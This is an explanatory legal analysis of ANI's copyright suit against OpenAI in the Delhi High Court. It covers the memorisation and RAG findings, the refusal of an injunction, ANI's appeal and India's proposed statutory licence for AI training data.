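These benefits come from ChatGPT as a whole, and most successful AI products could claim something similar. The judge did not ask how much they depended on ANI's articles. ANI makes this argument in its appeal against his finding that an injunction would harm the public and AI development, noting that OpenAI calls ANI's content a minuscule part of its training data. One answer is that if ANI won an injunction, other publishers could demand one too. Losing one agency's articles might make little difference, but losing most Indian news would matter more.

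SpicyIP supports the ruling but warns that the public benefit depends partly on free access to chatbots, which a few powerful companies might later withdraw. The blog suggests considering whether developers should have to offer free versions, or release model weights so that others can build competing chatbots.

### ANI's appeal

Jha, in *ANI files appeal before Delhi HC challenging denial of interim relief*, reported that ANI also argues that the public availability of its news does not entitle OpenAI to copy and store it. Justice Bansal relied on public availability only to reject the claim that OpenAI's copies came from an unlawful source. He relied on Section 52 for permission to store them, so ANI also has to show that his reading of that section is wrong.

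The Division Bench issued notice to OpenAI on 15 September but refused to restrain it immediately because OpenAI had not yet had a chance to be heard, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI vs ANI* (2026).

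## Did ChatGPT's answers copy ANI's articles, and must OpenAI stop or pay?

ANI has not yet shown that ChatGPT's answers copied its articles, and for now OpenAI does not have to stop or pay. In the July ruling, *ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. v. Open AI Opco LLC* (2026), Justice Bansal found that the answers ANI complained about could not have come from memorised training data. He also found that their wording was not close enough to ANI's to infringe, although he compared the wording in only two of ANI's nine examples. He refused the injunction because money could compensate ANI if it won at trial, and because an injunction might harm ChatGPT's users and Indian AI developers. A government committee has proposed making AI developers pay for the works they train on, but the proposal is not law.

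### ANI's argument about memorisation

ChatGPT writes every answer by converting tokens into readable words. ANI called this conversion a reconstruction of the training data, including its articles. That argument is too broad, because it would make every answer a reconstruction of ANI's articles, whatever the answer contains.

ANI had a better argument about repetition. It said OpenAI admits that its models can reproduce a passage word for word if the passage occurs many times in the training data. ANI's subscribers republish its wire reports, so a report may appear in that data far more often than an article published on one site.

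OpenAI described this kind of reproduction as a rare glitch that it was working to fix, and said ANI had not identified any case involving its own articles. OpenAI also filed evidence that ChatGPT gives different users different answers to the same prompt.

The two amici thought memorisation was possible but unusual. Adarsh Ramanujan said that a model works from patterns and does not need to keep the full text, though it may memorise unique information that fits no pattern. He said that if ChatGPT showed memorised text to users, that would be infringement even if OpenAI had not intended it. Arul George Scaria cited research in which deliberate attempts to extract training data succeeded for about 0.03% of sample images, mostly images that appeared more than 100 times in the data. Although the research tested images rather than text, its finding about duplicates supports ANI's point about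 wire copy.

Justice Bansal also quoted a passage from *Kadrey v Meta Platforms*, an American suit by authors. Meta's expert used prompts designed to extract training text, but could not get any of Meta's Llama models to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from the authors' books. The authors' own expert got the model most prone to reproducing text to produce 50 words and punctuation marks in 60% of tests. Justice Bansal had first attributed the passage to *Bartz v Anthropic*, and corrected the name in an order of 27 July.

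*Kadrey* is limited evidence about ChatGPT. Meta had trained its models not to reproduce copyrighted text, and the case concerned books. Fifty words are a trivial part of a novel but could be a sixth of a short news report.

### Why the examples pointed to web retrieval

Before ANI sued, the models available to it were GPT-4, whose training data ended in April 2022, and GPT-4o, whose training data ended in April 2024. Justice Bansal recorded these dates as undisputed. He listed eight of the ANI articles in the examples. All eight were published between 9 August and 30 September 2024, too late for either model to have memorised them in training.

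ChatGPT must therefore have found the information elsewhere. The judge inferred that it had used RAG to fetch material from ANI's website and described the answers as "in the nature of live links".

His reasoning seems sound, but it shows only that these answers did not come from memorisation. OpenAI's models may still have memorised older ANI articles. ANI could have tested this by switching off web search and asking ChatGPT about reports published before the cut-off dates, but its examples included no such test.

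### Comparing ChatGPT's wording with ANI's

OpenAI accepted that news articles can be protected literary works, even when anyone can read them for free. It disputed ANI's ownership of the articles on its site, but the judge was satisfied for now by a sample contract between ANI and its contributors.

Justice Bansal applied *R.G. Anand v Deluxe Films* (1978), a Supreme Court case about a play and a film, to decide whether ChatGPT had copied ANI's expression and not just its facts. One test from that case is whether a person who has seen both works would get the "unmistakable impression" that the later one is a copy. The judge also relied on *Eastern Book Company v D.B. Modak* (2008), in which the Supreme Court held that labour alone does not create copyright. ANI's spending on reporting therefore gives it no rights over the facts it uncovers.

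The judge thought a claimant should have to show closer similarity for news than for song lyrics, because a reporter has less creative freedom than a songwriter.

#### The news updates

In one example, ANI asked ChatGPT for the latest updates from ANI's website. An ANI headline read "Indian indices opened in green after ease in US inflation". ChatGPT wrote that Indian stock markets "saw a positive opening, buoyed by a global rally" after the inflation figures. Another headline was about government approval for a metro project in Bangalore, with 44.65 km of track and 31 stations. ChatGPT repeated both numbers in its own words.

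The judge found that even the headlines differed substantially from ChatGPT's updates. This is reasonable, because anyone may repeat a fact such as the length of a metro line.

#### The interview with Neeraj Chopra's mother

ANI's counsel focused on a harder example in oral argument. Neeraj Chopra, an Indian javelin thrower, won silver at the 2024 Olympics behind Arshad Nadeem of Pakistan. Chopra's mother praised Nadeem in a Hindi interview, which ANI translated into English for its report.

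ANI first asked ChatGPT what she had told the media about the Pakistani gold medallist. The answer had much the same substance as ANI's report, but the judge found that ChatGPT had used its own wording and added commentary. ANI then asked ChatGPT to try to give "exactly what she said". ChatGPT gave a quotation that partly matched the one in ANI's report, along with a paragraph of explanation that ANI had not written.

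Justice Bansal held that the matching quotation did not infringe ANI's copyright because the words belonged to Chopra's mother. Under Section 17(cc) of the Copyright Act, a person who gives a speech in public is the first owner of its copyright, and the judge applied the same principle to the interview. He said that she would also own the right to translate her words, and that ANI had produced no evidence that she had transferred her rights.

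This does not fully answer ANI's complaint about the translation. Chopra's mother spoke in Hindi, so ANI's staff chose the English words. A translator can own copyright in a translation separately from the speaker's rights in the original, but the judge did not consider whether ANI's English version qualified.

He also noted that ANI's article was much longer than the quotation, and that Indian courts compare works as a whole. OpenAI had cited *Star India v Leo Burnett*, a 2002 Bombay High Court decision, for that rule. But Section 14 also protects "any substantial part" of a work, and the Bombay court expressly left open whether copying one striking scene could be substantial copying of a film. One partial quotation may well be too little to infringe. Even so, a strict whole-work rule would make it hard for publishers to challenge answers that copied a few important paragraphs.

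#### The other examples

Justice Bansal did not compare the wording in the remaining seven examples because ANI's counsel had not addressed them in oral argument. OpenAI gave the judge a note arguing that none of ChatGPT's answers was substantially similar to ANI's articles, and ANI did not rebut it. His finding on the output claim therefore reflects both how ANI argued its application and what ChatGPT wrote.

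The judge also discussed the merger doctrine, which removes copyright protection from wording when there are very few ways to express a fact. Scaria had relied on it to argue that news should get little or no protection. SpicyIP calls the discussion puzzling, because the judge then compared the wording as he would for any protected work.

### Why the German ruling did not help ANI

ANI cited *GEMA v OpenAI*, in which the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI on 11 November 2025. GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, had shown that ChatGPT reproduced song lyrics with online search turned off. The court found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics.

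Justice Bansal distinguished the Munich case on three grounds: ANI's articles appeared after training had ended, ChatGPT had not substantially reproduced them, and ANI had used "adversarial" prompts, which are designed to manipulate a model's output. The Munich court had found that simple prompts were enough to produce the lyrics.

The difference in dates is decisive, but the point about prompts is weaker because the judge relied largely on ANI's use of the word "exactly". SpicyIP calls this a stretch, since adversarial prompting usually involves instructions that bypass or wear down a model's safeguards. An ordinary reader might well ask for someone's exact words. The blog suggests users should be liable when they deliberately defeat adequate safeguards, and developers should be liable when a simple prompt produces a copy.

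ANI also relied on *Advance Local Media v Cohere*, in which American publishers sued an AI developer. The American court refused to dismiss their claim at an early stage and accepted that summaries which substitute for articles could infringe. Justice Bansal pointed out that those publishers had given 75 examples of copying and alleged that 50 were verbatim. ANI's evidence was thin by comparison, but *Cohere* still helps ANI because the alleged copying there involved RAG.

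### What the judge left for trial

Justice Bansal said it was at best disputed whether OpenAI's models retain and reproduce ANI's articles, and that only a trial could settle the question. ANI would need evidence about articles published before the cut-off dates.

The judge said ANI had not pleaded that answers produced with RAG infringe copyright and had raised the point only in argument. Ramanujan advised leaving it for trial. Yet in his conclusion, the judge found that ChatGPT's RAG answers did not infringe because they were not substantially similar to ANI's articles. The judge's two statements are consistent if the finding covers only the answers before him. A future RAG answer that reproduced most of an article could still infringe. He also did not decide whether ChatGPT needs permission for any copy it makes while fetching a page.

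The court did not rule on ANI's complaint that ChatGPT attributed invented stories to it. ANI raised the issue when it cited *Cohere*, in which publishers had complained of invented articles carrying their names. ANI described that as a classic claim of passing off, which means misrepresenting one business's goods as another's. Justice Bansal discussed *Cohere* only in relation to copying. Copyright fits this complaint poorly because an invented story has no ANI original to copy.

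### Why OpenAI does not have to stop

Justice Bansal found no prima facie case, which was enough to refuse the injunction. He also considered the hardship to each side, and that reasoning would matter if the Division Bench disagreed with him about infringement.

#### Blocking OpenAI's crawlers

ANI could have blocked OpenAI's crawlers from its website but had not. OpenAI had already excluded the site from training and said it had also blocked the site from ChatGPT's search function.

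ANI pointed to the copies of its articles on subscribers' websites, but the judge answered that subscribers could block OpenAI too, and might have commercial reasons not to. This is the weakest part of his reasoning on hardship. A newspaper may want its pages to appear in ChatGPT's search results, but that choice does not show that ANI agreed to the copying. Blocking a crawler now also does not affect copies that OpenAI has already made.

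#### Compensation

ANI argued that ChatGPT's quotations and summaries drew readers away from its website and reduced its advertising income. It also said that OpenAI's conduct limited ANI's opportunities to sell AI-generated summaries. But as the judge had noted when assessing fairness, ANI had shown no loss of subscribers or syndication income.

He also relied on ANI's pre-suit offer to license its content to OpenAI for US$7.5 million. If ANI could price its content, he reasoned, a court could compensate it with damages. OpenAI said that nobody could compensate it in the same way if it complied with an injunction and then won the suit.

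The offer is good evidence that ANI's main concern was payment. It is a less reliable guide to the amount, because it covered ANI's video and photographs as well as its text. By this reasoning, any publisher that offers a licence also weakens its case for an injunction against a company that refuses to buy one.

ANI also said that OpenAI was enriching itself unjustly by paying comparable news organisations but not ANI. That argument supports a claim for money more than an urgent order to stop.

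#### Harm to users and Indian developers

Justice Bansal said an injunction would harm millions of ChatGPT users in India, many of whom do not pay for it. He feared it would also hold back Indian language models. Sarvam AI, an Indian company, had launched models in February 2026, while the case was still being argued.

An injunction would have bound only OpenAI, so any harm to Indian developers would have come indirectly, through similar suits by other publishers. The effect on users would have depended on the terms of the order. An order not to crawl ANI's website would have changed little, since OpenAI says it has already stopped. An order to delete ANI's articles would have been more serious. OpenAI argued that deletion would give ANI its final remedy before trial and conflict with a duty under US law to preserve the training data.

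### Who should pay for training data?

Justice Bansal gave no figures to support his view that licensing training data from multiple sources would make language models "economically unviable". India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT), which oversees the Copyright Office, has taken a different approach.

In December 2025, a committee set up by DPIIT published its proposal in *One Nation One License One Payment*. The committee's members included Ramanujan and Ameet Datta, a lawyer for the news publishers and record labels that intervened on ANI's side. It knew about the Delhi litigation but thought it unwise to wait for a final decision.

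The committee agreed with the judge that developers could not negotiate with every copyright owner. It noted that online content might belong to a billion owners, and that the cost of so many negotiations would keep new companies out of the market. But it proposed a paid licence rather than free training. A single licence, created by statute, would cover every developer.

#### How the scheme would work

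Developers would pay a percentage of the revenue they earn from AI systems trained on copyright works. They would pay nothing until they commercialised a system, according to BestMediaInfo's *Govt AI panel backs blanket copyright license and royalties for GenAI training*. A government-appointed committee would set the rates, which the parties could challenge in court.

The money would go to a new non-profit body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training. Its members would be organisations that represent copyright owners, one for each class of work. These organisations would pay their own members, as well as non-members who had registered their works.

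Under the scheme, copyright owners could not withhold their works from training. Developers would need lawful access, so they could not bypass a paywall, but once they had paid for access they could train on the material without further permission. The scheme also includes retrospective royalties, according to BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India*. That could matter to OpenAI, which has already trained its models.

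Under the scheme, ANI would receive payment without a lawsuit over whether training infringes copyright, but it could no longer refuse to let its articles be used for training or set its own price for that use. It is also unclear who would collect ANI's share. None of the four copyright societies that DPIIT lists as registered in India covers news articles, so another organisation would have to collect it.

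#### Free training or paid training

DPIIT's main argument for payment is that free training would weaken the incentive to create new work. The News Broadcasters & Digital Association told the committee that AI summaries compete directly with news reports, which earn most of their money soon after publication. Justice Bansal found no evidence that ChatGPT had replaced ANI's articles. The two positions are compatible because he assessed one agency's evidence, while the committee considered the whole market.

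The committee also doubted that the fair dealing exception could give developers certainty, because courts apply it case by case. The July ruling helps OpenAI for now, but another publisher with better evidence of lost income might get a different result.

ANI cited several OpenAI licences, including one with Condé Nast, and DPIIT also lists deals with News Corp, The Atlantic and Le Monde. These deals show that OpenAI can afford to license some large publishers, which weakens the judge's statement if "multiple sources" means a few dozen companies. They do not show that OpenAI could reach agreements with millions of smaller owners, or that an Indian start-up could afford the same deals.

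#### Objections and current status

Nasscom, the Indian technology industry association, dissented from the committee's proposal. It wanted the law to permit commercial and non-commercial training on lawfully accessed works. Its plan would have let owners opt out, using a machine-readable notice for material freely available online and a contract for restricted material. The other members rejected this, arguing that small creators might not know how to opt out and could not easily check whether developers had complied. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology supported the majority.

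Copyright owners had asked the committee for voluntary licensing, which would let them refuse. The digital rights group SFLC.in made a similar objection in SFLC.in's *Comments on DPIIT Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright (Part 1)*, saying that creators would lose control over their work. Scaria, the other amicus, questioned the royalty in an article of May 2026 entitled *An AI Tax in the Name of Copyright?*

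DPIIT invited public comments on the paper, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, an international technology trade body, filed its response on 4 February 2026 (CCIA, 2026). The committee had promised a second paper for that month, on who owns AI-generated material and who is liable when it infringes copyright. By 4 October it had not prepared that paper and had gone quiet, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). The licensing scheme remains a proposal, and Parliament would have to amend the Copyright Act before OpenAI owed ANI anything under it.
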